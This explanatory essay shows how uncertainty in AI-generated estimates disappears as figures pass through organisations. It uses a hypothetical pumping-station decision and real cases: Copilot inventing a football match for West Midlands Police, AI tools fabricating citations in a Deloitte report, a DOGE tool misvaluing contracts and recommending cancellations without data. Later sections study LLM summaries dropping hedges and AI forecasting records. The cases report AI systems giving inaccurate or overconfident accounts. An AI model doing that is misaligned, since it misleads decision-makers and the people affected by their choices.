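Suppose the manager copies two figures, 4,370,000 and 0.02, from the chat model's answer into a spreadsheet. An analyst multiplies the £40 million cost of a failure by 0.02, subtracts the result from the £1 million extra cost of early replacement, and finds that waiting saves £200,000 on average. The finance team reports this saving to the board, which agrees to wait.

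| Document | What it contains | What a reader can no longer see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat answer | £4.37 million, with a 90% range of £4.1 to £4.8 million; a 2% chance of failure; a few sentences about the pumps | – |
| Spreadsheet | 4,370,000 and 0.02 | The range, the manager's question and the fact that a chat model supplied the figures |
| Board paper | "Deferring replacement saves £200,000" | The 2%, and the 2.5% threshold above which waiting costs more |
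| Minutes | "Risk analysis supports deferral" | Every number |

The range disappears in this example without anyone lying or making an arithmetical mistake, because a spreadsheet cell holds one number and there is nowhere to record doubt unless somebody adds a column. The board paper then leaves out the 2% risk, the figure a director was most likely to question. A chief engineer who would have objected to that figure for a station of that age has no obvious reason to object to a saving of £200,000. Yet if the true risk is 4%, waiting costs £600,000 more on average than replacing the station now.

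People can also come to trust the figure more as it is passed along. The manager may already be more confident after talking to the model, like the executives who consulted ChatGPT about Nvidia's share price. A year later, a colleague who needs a failure rate for a similar station finds 0.02 in the company's spreadsheet and treats it as the company's own figure.

Keeping the doubt in the board paper would have taken little space. If the chief engineer had told the analyst that any risk from 1% to 5% was plausible, the paper could have shown that waiting could have any result from a £600,000 saving to an extra cost of £1 million. The directors would then have seen that the decision depended on the risk figure.

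### What AI summaries leave out

The finance team may well use a language model to write the board paper too. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested whether ten models preserved the limits of a finding when they summarised it. They collected 4,900 summaries of abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described whole groups instead of the people studied, used the present tense instead of the past, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

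One abstract reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of a diabetes drug controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the dose, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When the prompt simply asked for a summary, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries contained one, as did 89 of LLaMA 3.3's and 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 full articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the AI summaries.

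Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made most of them worse. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims, so these counts include some harmless rewording. Newer models have also replaced all ten.

In a later experiment, reported in *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a short news story through chains of 100 AI agents. Each agent ran on Gemini 3.0 Flash and was told to share the important parts with the next. In the story, a city planned to spend $4.7 million on renovating libraries, and a councillor argued that the budget was likely to increase. They measured the half-life of each kind of information, meaning the number of steps before half of it was gone, and found that it was over 100 steps for the sum of money and one step for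 hedged language. They tracked only two hedges in one story, but a half-life of one step matters even in an organisation that summarises a document only once or twice. People who read the text at the end of such chains found it more credible than the original and remembered the facts less well.

AI summaries can also make an assertive text sound more tentative. In another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments, ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, they started between 2.4 and 7.2, and all of them ended close to 4.4. A board that received such texts could hardly tell a guess from a well-tested finding by the wording. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) found a similar fault in an AI go-between that interviewed people and answered questions on their behalf. The go-between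 presented facts, inferences and uncertain claims with equal confidence because its stored notes didn't adequately distinguish them.

Spoken doubts may be especially easy to lose. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that AI summaries of Japanese video transcripts tended to lose conversational hedges, while formal hedges increased slightly or showed no clear change. If the same is true of meetings, an engineer's "I wouldn't swear to that" is less likely to reach AI-written minutes than a formal caveat.

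A good model with specific instructions can preserve much more. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) gave AI agents a brief containing twelve facts, such as names, quantities and deadlines, and told each agent to pass on the whole brief. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts remained after six steps in every format. All of them remained when Zeng told the model to convey every fact and copy numbers, names and codes exactly. A much smaller model lost 18 to 39% of the facts. Zeng did not test hedges, but a company could reasonably tell a model to copy every range, condition and source exactly, rather than just telling it to be accurate.

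Faithful copying also preserves mistakes. When Zeng inserted a wrong name halfway through the small model's chains, the error was still there three steps later in 83 to 100% of chains, depending on the format.

### Wrong figures and invented sources

Public records show how AI errors have passed through organisations. Some were wrong figures and others were invented sources, and each needs a different check. Looking up a source shows whether it exists, but a figure can be wrong when its source is real or right when its source is invented.

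In March 2025, a software engineer at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, wrote an AI tool to pick out contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and the results. The tool had flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". It had also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000.

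According to ProPublica's analysis of the engineer's instructions, he used older models and showed them only the first 10,000 characters of each document. In some cases the document was an outdated version of the contract, and in others the model picked up an irrelevant number. The correct values were already in public databases, so the model's figures were not estimates in the strict sense. Somebody could easily have checked them by looking up a few contracts, or by sorting the list by value and asking why so many had the same price.

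The tool also gave reasons when it had no information. For one contract, it marked every field "not found" but still recommended cancellation, on the assumption that the work was administrative. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients.

The engineer passed the list to department employees with the "munchable" contracts at the top, but it is unclear how much they relied on it. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research, though this doesn't prove that the tool caused the cancellations. The engineer said that staff later corrected the wrong values and that people reviewed every cancellation, and the department described several rounds of review. However, employees said the process was so opaque that they couldn't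 see who made the final decisions. Without that information, nobody can tell how much harm the errors did. Two senators later asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations, according to ProPublica.

Deloitte's report for the Australian government contained invented sources. The firm was reviewing the computer system behind the government's compliance rules for welfare recipients, under a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. In August 2025, after the report came out, a journalist passed on an academic's concerns about its references. Correspondence released by Deloitte's client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, lists two books that their supposed author had not written and a journal article that did not appear to exist. The report also included a made-up quotation from a court judgment, according to Paoli (2025).

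Deloitte explained the errors in a letter released by Australia's Department of Finance. At the end of the project, its team had used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. They did not look up each citation after the AI had finished. Deloitte (2025) later apologised to the client and accepted that it had not followed appropriate review processes.

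Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, but maintained that its findings were unchanged. They may well be sound, since a claim can be true even if its footnote is false. But the client had paid for independent assurance, and readers can't use invented references to check it. Other organisations may also rely on such reports. The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* reports that in 2026 KPMG withdrew a study containing false case studies, and adds that organisations often cite consultancies' reports to justify their own positions.

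The West Midlands Police case involved an invented football match and several exaggerated claims. On 16 October 2025, a safety advisory group convened by Birmingham City Council decided that fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa. The police had recommended this, largely because of disorder when the club played in Amsterdam in 2024. The group met again on 24 October to reconsider, and the police gave it a written report describing a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

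In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, traced the match to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and listed it as one of eight inaccuracies. Another was a claim that the Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam. The force's own records gave the number as about 2,000, and the Dutch commanders told inspectors it was 1,200. The then chief constable later called the 5,000 figure a "professional assumption", according to the MPs' inquiry report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026). The force had reported an assumption as a fact, which is uncertainty absorption whether or not AI was involved.

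The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because it first appeared eight days later. But the MPs found that a police letter of 10 October, written before the decision, already contained questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of which came from an AI search. The force had a system for checking such material, but Cooke found that some of the information in the report had bypassed it, and that those who gave approval at the most senior level had missed the errors.

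Policing the match cost about £2 million even without the away fans, and nobody can say how much of that, if any, was due to AI. The damage to trust is clearer. The chief constable twice told the MPs that the false match had not come from AI, then corrected this in writing. The MPs concluded that he had not misled them intentionally. He retired in January 2026 after ministers said they had lost confidence in him. In August the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member (IOPC, 2026). The investigation doesn't mean that disciplinary action will follow (Police Professional, *Former WMP chief constable investigated for gross misconduct*).

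These cases are evidence of how organisations handle AI output. None involved an AI forecast that proved wrong, so they give no reason to distrust a forecasting system with a good record. They came to light because journalists, academics or inspectors looked closely, so they can't show how common such errors are.

### What surveys of executives can support

ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* describes a 2026 survey of UK business leaders by GWI, a company that sells consumer survey data. In the survey, 56% said they had relied on an insight from AI for a major decision and later learned that it was wrong or misleading. Only 29% said they verified AI outputs "most of the time", while 31% checked occasionally and 36% used a different AI tool to check, which helps only if the tools don't make the same errors. ITPro gives no sample size.

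The 56% sounds alarming, but it doesn't show that AI insights are usually wrong. The question covers every decision a leader has made with AI. Suppose each leader had made 20 major decisions this way, and each insight had an independent 4% chance of being wrong. The share of leaders with at least one bad experience would be:

1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56

So the result is compatible with insights that are right 96% of the time. It also lacks a comparison with advice from people, and most experienced managers could probably recall a major decision based on a colleague's mistaken analysis. But leaders can report only the errors they discovered, so the true share could be higher.

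ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop* describes a survey of 270 chief financial officers by Datarails, which sells finance software. Finance teams spent 26% of their working week checking AI output. Two thirds of respondents said their most common frustration was a confident answer based on incorrect data, and 56% said AI had given team members different answers to the same prompt and data. Only 5% would hand an AI-produced financial report to the board without human review.

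GWI found that regular checking was uncommon, and Datarails found that it took up a quarter of the week. Both findings could be true, because finance teams probably check figures more than business leaders in general do, and the questions were different. The 26% is an estimate, and few companies are likely to time this work. The 5% is based on what officers say they would do, and some might count a quick glance as review.

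Each company also benefits from its result. GWI's chief executive said that businesses need representative evidence from real people, which his company sells. Datarails concluded that companies want a new kind of governed finance system. A sponsor's interest is more likely to affect which questions it asks and which results it publicises than whether the answers are true. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many managers have acted on wrong AI output and that many worry about it. They can't show how often AI estimates are wrong, what the errors cost or whether people would have made fewer.

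### Who answers for the number?

GWI also asked the leaders who is responsible when a decision based on AI goes wrong. Of these leaders, 34% said responsibility is shared, 23% named the organisation, 22% the AI provider and 20% the employee who used the output.

Outsiders can usually hold the organisation responsible. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its chatbot, according to a commentary in the Observer. Deloitte likewise had to repay its client, whatever part its AI tools had played. Responsibility is harder to settle within an organisation, or between several organisations that contributed to one decision.

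After the Birmingham ban, the police and crime commissioner, who oversees the force, told MPs that the safety advisory group was accountable for the decision. In Birmingham City Council's *Statement regarding Home Affairs Committee report* (2026), the council's leader called the police the "key drivers" of the decision, though he accepted that the council had to make changes too. Both had a point, because the group made the decision and the police supplied most of the case for it. The group had not wanted to second-guess expert advice.

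It helps to separate responsibility for the decision from responsibility for the figure. At the water company, the directors answer for the decision to wait. The manager who copied the 2% into the spreadsheet is the best person to answer for the figure. The manager didn't calculate it, but knows the question and which model was used, and can keep the full reply. Nobody later in the process can recover this information if the manager doesn't save it.

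This would be unfair if the manager had neither the time nor the knowledge to check the figure. The engineer at Veterans Affairs had 30 days to review tens of thousands of contracts. Whoever sets such a deadline shares responsibility for the checks that people have no time to do. But a manager with no time to check a figure can still label it as unchecked.

Many organisations rely on a required sign-off, but the three cases show that a signature doesn't guarantee a check. Deloitte's staff had reviewed the AI output, and senior police had approved the report. Sign-offs that catch an error rarely make the news, so these cases don't show that sign-offs never work, and Deloitte's review did correct some mistakes. The cases and surveys can't establish whether a required signature changes behaviour. To find out, researchers would have to plant errors in similar documents and compare how many errors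 people find with and without a required signature.

Requiring more sign-offs could let more errors through. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 60% of errors. Two equally careful reviewers who miss errors independently would catch 84%, since 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. But if each relaxes because the other will also look, and catches only 30%, together they would catch 51%, which is fewer than one careful reviewer would catch alone.

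Asking for a stronger justification can also backfire. After the Birmingham group's first meeting, its chair asked the police for a clearer rationale, and their letter in reply included some of the questionable claims about Amsterdam. The chair then wanted the report for the meeting of 24 October to be "robust", and that report contained more errors than the letter. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that the group had given the police a chance to harden their evidence when it should have challenged that evidence. People who have already made a recommendation tend to look for support for it, and a chat model can generate plausible support in seconds.

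A sign-off is more informative if the signer has to state what they checked. The water company's directors would then learn that the 2% came from a chat model and that nobody had compared it with the company's failure records, which a signature under "approved" would not show.

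## What a track record shows, for people and for AI

Suppose the directors ask about the 2% and learn that it came from a forecasting system. Its maker advertises an excellent track record, meaning that the system's past estimates scored well on questions whose answers are now known. Psychologists have spent more than a decade studying how far such a record can be relied on when the forecaster is a person. AI systems now have impressive records too, but these can mislead in ways that rarely matter with people.

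### What tournaments showed about people

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes tournaments as competitions on equal terms that show which people, teams or algorithms give more accurate probabilities, and on which topics. The best-known series ran from 2011 to 2015. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that a research agency of the US intelligence community funded five university groups to predict hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. The groups could use any method, and the one with the best Brier score won.

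One group, the Good Judgment Project, also ran experiments on its volunteers. It randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, with or without training in probability (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average the available estimates and watch for overconfidence. After the first year, the researchers named the 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, superforecasters and put them into five elite teams.

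The table shows average Brier scores in the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts. The scores are half the published ones because Mellers and colleagues used Brier's original scale from 0 to 2.

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, no training | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| In a team, no training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
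| In a team, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as people working alone were in its final week. Mellers and her colleagues found a similar advantage in a follow-up paper. The Hindustan Times reports that, 300 days ahead, superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

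If the most accurate forecasters in the first year had mostly been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second. Mellers and colleagues found no sign of this, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, on a wide range of topics. But the researchers did not assign people to the elite teams at random, and members of those teams worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in ordinary teams. Better teammates and more effort could have hidden some of this decline.

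Other evidence points to lasting differences in skill. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants and found their skill surprisingly consistent over time. Cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted skill.

The effects of training and teamwork are more controversial. Participants could choose which questions to answer and when, so some may have looked skilled because they picked easy questions or waited until the outcome was nearly certain. When Hauenstein and colleagues controlled for such factors statistically in a 2024 reanalysis, *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, the benefits of teams and training shrank, disappeared or in some cases reversed. Mellers, in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, replies that choosing questions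 and timing forecasts are part of the skill. She proposes a joint experiment in which everybody answers the same questions in the same period. Until somebody runs it, a company that can't choose an easier question or wait should be cautious about the size of these gains.

Identifying a good forecaster also takes many questions. The Good Judgment Project picked superforecasters by their rank after a season of about nine months and more than 100 questions, according to Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*. They treat forecasting skill as separate from expertise. Even when a CV shows that someone is an expert, only scored forecasts can show that the person forecasts well.

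### AI systems against the best people

The main evidence that AI has caught up is the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. ForecastBench is the institute's test of predictions about events that haven't happened yet. Half of its questions come from data series (for example, will a French weather station be warmer on one date than on another?), and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting sites (for example, will Messi score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo?).

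The top system came from the company Cassi AI. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions, and 17 entries did so on an early leaderboard for data questions. The institute says the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

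AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, which ended on 5 September 2026. Hundreds of entrants on Metaculus, a forecasting website, had predicted things like oil prices and limits on data centres. The Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best. The rules also rewarded being close to the truth for longest, which suits AI systems because they can revise their forecasts at any hour. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, although its author now thinks AI is close to human performance.

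A few months earlier, Metaculus (2026) had said its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them in mid-2027. The Cup result doesn't directly contradict this, because the professionals are a selected group that Metaculus compares with AI separately.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but two of its objections deserve attention.

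Its first objection is that the superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating. The institute accepts that its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. The extrapolation adjusts each forecaster's score for question difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score, so forecasters who answered different questions can be compared.

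*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous recalculation of the scores, checked whether the humans had received a favourable mix of questions. Correcting for the mix barely changed their score. The benchmark is also the median of 39 people's forecasts, which is usually harder to beat than a typical member's forecast. Still, only 57 of their market questions have known answers, so the test could easily miss a real difference. The adjustment also does not show how well superforecasters would do today in teams, with AI doing their research. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but the results do not seem to have appeared by early December.

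The second objection concerns copying, because forecasters on ForecastBench see the market's price for each market question, and that price is itself a good forecast. GPT-4.5's predictions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, so it added almost nothing to them. Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying the price, on a scale where perfect forecasts earn 100 and always answering 50% earns 50.

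| Forecasts on market questions | Score |
| --- | --- |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

About three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying. Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than "the price they were handed", but that calculation uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days newer than the price in the prompt. No entry demonstrably beat this newer price after correcting for the 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat it when tested alone.

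The copying objection therefore applies to most entries, but it doesn't distinguish the best system from the superforecasters, who also saw the market price. It also can't explain the results on data questions, which have no market forecast to copy. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) is further evidence that AI can add information. On 1,610 prediction-market questions, combining that system's forecasts with the market's did better than the market alone.

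Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and its output described heavy reliance on market-based trackers. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters were surer than the market of a rate cut in September 2025, and were right. But a 92% forecast of an event that happens already has a Brier score of 0.0064, where zero is perfect, so greater certainty improved their score very little on that question. Stories of AI systems making fortunes on betting sites are also weak evidence, because people hear about the winners and seldom about the losers.

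The combined evidence suggests that the leading AI systems are roughly level with human forecasters on public questions that resolve within months. This doesn't apply to every product with a forecasting feature. According to a later post on Astral Codex Ten, ordinary chat models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

### Did the answers leak?

The argument "it forecast well before, so trust this estimate" depends on three premises:

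1. The past scores reflect foresight, not leaked answers.
2. The system that produced this estimate is the one that earned the scores.
3. The new question resembles the questions behind the scores.

Live tournaments such as ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup satisfy the first premise for both people and machines, because everyone forecasts before the outcome. But waiting for outcomes takes months, so developers often use backtests, in which a system "predicts" events that have already happened. Few people would be impressed by an engineer who estimated how likely last year's breakdowns were after they had happened. A backtest is a similar exercise, but it rests on the assumption that the model doesn't know the results.

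*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this assumption can fail. One is that the choice of question can give away the answer. Suppose a test in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model can use the fact that the test contains only settled questions to infer that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had a similar flaw.

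Search tools can also leak answers. Paleka and colleagues restricted a search to pages from before October 2024 and still found one that mentioned that month's Nobel Peace Prize winner. A search for "Wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, ranked the city's virology institute prominently, probably because the search engine's rankings reflected what became important later. A model's stated training cutoff isn't a guarantee either, so Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after it.

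A small leak can improve a score a great deal. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as something that pulls an honest forecast part of the way, w, towards the true outcome. Suppose an honest forecast would have been 40% and the event happened. The squared error is 0.6² = 0.36. If a faint memory of the event pulls the forecast halfway to 100%, it becomes 70% and the error falls to 0.3² = 0.09. In general:

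share of the squared error removed = 1 − (1 − w)²

When leaked information moves a forecast halfway to the actual outcome, the squared error falls by 75%. When it moves the forecast 30% of the way, the squared error falls by 51%. This calculation assumes that leaked information never misleads the model. By the same calculation, leaks matter most for surprising events, where a forecast made without them would have been far from the outcome.

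Leaks are hard to detect by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on events after that date, which the models couldn't have memorised. Four of them still did significantly better on the earlier of these events, a pattern that auditors usually take as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie attribute it to the models legitimately knowing more about the period just before their data ends.

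Proposed improvements to leakage checks include looking for a sudden jump in errors exactly at the training cutoff and comparing the model with one whose training data ends earlier. These checks found one sign of leakage in leading models, and no significant leakage at the tested dates in five others that had looked suspicious. The checks can miss small leaks, but the result is a reason not to dismiss every backtest.

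*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that telling a model to ignore later knowledge fails because models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge dates from before the cutoff. If the water company is considering a system with a backtested record, it should ask who chose the questions and whether the answers could have reached the system through its training or its search tool.

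### Is it still the same forecaster?

The tournament research suggests that an engineer who forecasts well this year will keep most of that skill next year. A forecasting system's track record may be a weaker guide, because its maker can replace the language model, rewrite the instructions and change the search tool without changing the system's name.

A newer model isn't always a better forecaster. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without search or other information. They compared the models on the questions that resolved after June 2025. The four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" for every question would have scored 0.216. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was no better than Sonnet 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly but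 significantly worse than Opus 4.1.

These models are no longer current, and the test is weak evidence about upgrades to full systems with search, which have improved rapidly. But it does show that one version's track record does not prove that the next version is accurate.

The information a model receives matters even more. ForecastBench ran its own test models on identical questions with and without the market price. Including the price raised their scores in 29 of 30 runs, typically by about 16 points. In practice, changing a model's inputs makes it a different forecaster. No market sets a price on the failure of a particular pumping station, so a record earned with market prices may overstate how well the system the company is buying will predict one.

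Refusing all upgrades wouldn't solve the problem, because a model's knowledge becomes out of date. The company can test each new version on its own breakdown records, which no model has trained on unless they have been published or shared. Old public questions are less suitable, because the new version's training data may contain the answers.

### Is it the same kind of question?

Superforecasters did well on many topics, but mostly on questions that lasted a few months. The questions Mellers and colleagues used stayed open for an average of 102 days. A person's good record on elections is therefore an uncertain guide to how well they can estimate the life of a pump. The evidence suggests even more caution when judging an AI by its record.

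Li and colleagues found that accuracy varied much more between subjects than between versions of Claude. Geopolitics was the best subject for Opus 4.1, with a Brier score of 0.102, and the worst for Opus 4.6, at 0.229. There were only 34 geopolitical questions, so part of this could be chance, but an overall score doesn't show how accurate a model is on a particular subject. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving models extra news improved their accuracy in some fields and reduced it in others. The models sometimes gave too much weight to rumours or recent events, or strayed from the question's definitions.

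The pumping-station question differs from tournament questions in four ways that could matter:

- **It is conditional.** The board needs the chance of failure if it waits. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on "if this, then what?" questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement, but still thought the systems were behind top superforecasters.
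- **It may be causal.** If the board asks whether extra maintenance would help, records could show that the stations with the most maintenance visits fail most often. Engineers visit the stations that are in trouble, so this wouldn't mean that visits cause failures. The institute is testing whether AI can make this distinction in a strategy game, where researchers can replay the same game with one thing changed.
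- **It may be long-range.** The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. A forecast of how long a new station will last can't earn a score for decades, and AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to have such a record.
- **It depends on private information.** Telling the Future describes an AI system that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one forecast. Fast reading of public documents is a great advantage in tournaments, but it won't help much if the best evidence is a maintenance log that nobody has scanned.

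A forecaster with an excellent overall record can still be wrong about a whole field. Astral Codex Ten notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. A well-calibrated forecaster can have one such miss, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest that forecasters who start from historical frequencies do badly when a field is changing quickly.

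### Do the reasons explain the number?

A track record can support an estimate even when nobody knows how the forecaster reached it. The forecaster's stated reasons matter when the new question is unlike the old ones, because readers will use them to judge whether the method still applies. The reasons can support that judgement only if they reflect how the forecaster actually reached the estimate.

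People's explanations aren't fully reliable either, but a board can question an engineer and check whether the answers are consistent. In the forecasting teams that Mellers and colleagues studied, members who commented more tended to be more accurate. This suggests that the discussion was connected to the forecasts, though it doesn't prove that the comments described the members' thinking correctly.

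The evidence on AI is indirect. In the Financial Times test, the system described relying on market trackers and its forecasts did follow the market closely, so its explanation fits its behaviour. But experts told Astral Codex Ten that a forecasting system instructed to assume rapid AI progress gives higher numbers on every question about AI without really working out the implications. Such a system could still write a paragraph of reasons for each number.

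The company can test an explanation by changing the facts in it. If the answer cites forty-year-old pumps as the main risk, an engineer can ask again with the pumps' age changed to five years. If the estimate stays at 2%, the pumps' age probably had little effect on it. If the estimate falls to 0.5%, age does affect it, but the engineer still doesn't know whether the size of the effect is right.

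### Human methods as prompts

People seemed to forecast better after 45 minutes of training. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether putting the same advice in a prompt would help four models from 2024. The models were asked 100 ForecastBench questions with a plain request for a probability, then with 37 variations of the prompt. One variation told the model to start from how often similar events had happened, and another asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur.

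In the main analysis, no prompt significantly improved accuracy. The prompts about 100 similar cases and about past frequencies did best, lowering the Brier score by 0.014 and 0.011, and both gains were significant in a simpler analysis. Two prompts clearly reduced accuracy. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, which means revising a starting probability with each piece of evidence, raised the Brier score by 0.030. A prompt to propose, evaluate and select answers raised it by 0.033.

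Schoenegger and colleagues found no significant improvement over the plain request in their main analysis when they combined the most promising instructions into longer prompts, used prompts written by AI companies' automatic tools, or added two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A prompt written by superforecasters, which asked for odds under several conditions, made forecasts significantly worse.

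Base rates may still be useful to a model despite this result. In the table of human scores, training lowered the middle-period score of people working alone by 0.015, not much more than the gain from the base-rate prompt. An experiment with 100 questions can easily miss an effect that small. Some models may also consider past frequencies without being asked, so a prompt would add little. Results could differ for current models, but there is no good reason to assume that a prompt written in the style of a superforecaster will make a model forecast like one.

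Developers have had more success building such methods into the system as steps. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters it and combines forecasts from several models. This resembles what good human teams do. But the Hindustan Times doubts that elaborate designs are decisive. A bot that one man built in less than 150 hours won the September Cup, beating four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

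### What carries over

The methods researchers developed to judge human forecasters work for machines with little change, because they require only the forecasts and the outcomes.

A track record first requires a question with a definite answer. "Will the station pump less than half its rated flow for more than 24 hours during 2027?" works because two people who disagree about the risk can later agree on what happened. "Will the station fail?" is too vague, since a pump that stops for an hour might or might not count.

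Base rates are a starting point and a standard of comparison for AI estimates, as they are for people's. If 4% of the company's stations of this age fail each year, a system adds nothing unless its estimates are more accurate than answering 4% every time. An estimate of 2% for this station needs evidence that the station is safer than others of its age.

The scoring rules used for human forecasters also work for AI, but the Brier score alone is not sensitive enough for rare events. If 4% of stations fail, always answering 4% gives an average Brier score of 0.0384, and always answering 2% gives 0.0388. Early replacement is worth the money only when the chance of failure is above 2.5%, so two systems with almost the same score could lead to opposite decisions. The company should therefore also count how often stations fail after a forecast of about 2%.

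Checking whether forecasts of small risks are calibrated takes far more cases than spotting a superforecaster. Among 100 stations with a forecast of 2%, two failures would look like perfect calibration. But if the true risk were 4%, there would still be a 23% chance of seeing two or fewer. With 1,000 such forecasts, the company would expect 20 failures at a 2% risk and 40 at 4%, and could tell the two risks apart unless a single bad winter caused most of the failures.

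The company doesn't have to wait years to collect them. If it has 200 similar stations and five years of breakdown records, it can give the system only the files that existed at the start of each year and ask for 1,000 forecasts. If each one cost $8, as the forecast about colds did, the total would be about $8,000. The company should record the date, exact question, files, prompt and system version for each forecast, so that it knows which version and setup the score applies to.

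## Is agreement between AI systems evidence?

Collecting 1,000 scored forecasts takes work, so the manager may do a quicker check by comparing one AI tool with others, as some leaders in the GWI survey did. The manager puts the pumping-station question to four more chat models, and all five estimates are about 2%. The board would have good reason to feel reassured if five engineers had separately arrived at that figure, but whether the models' agreement should reassure it depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

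### What averaging removes

Suppose a station cost £4.8 million and three engineers had estimated £4.0, £4.6 and £5.5 million. Their estimates were off by about £570,000 on average. The average of the three, £4.7 million, was off by only £100,000, because the high estimate largely offset the two low ones.

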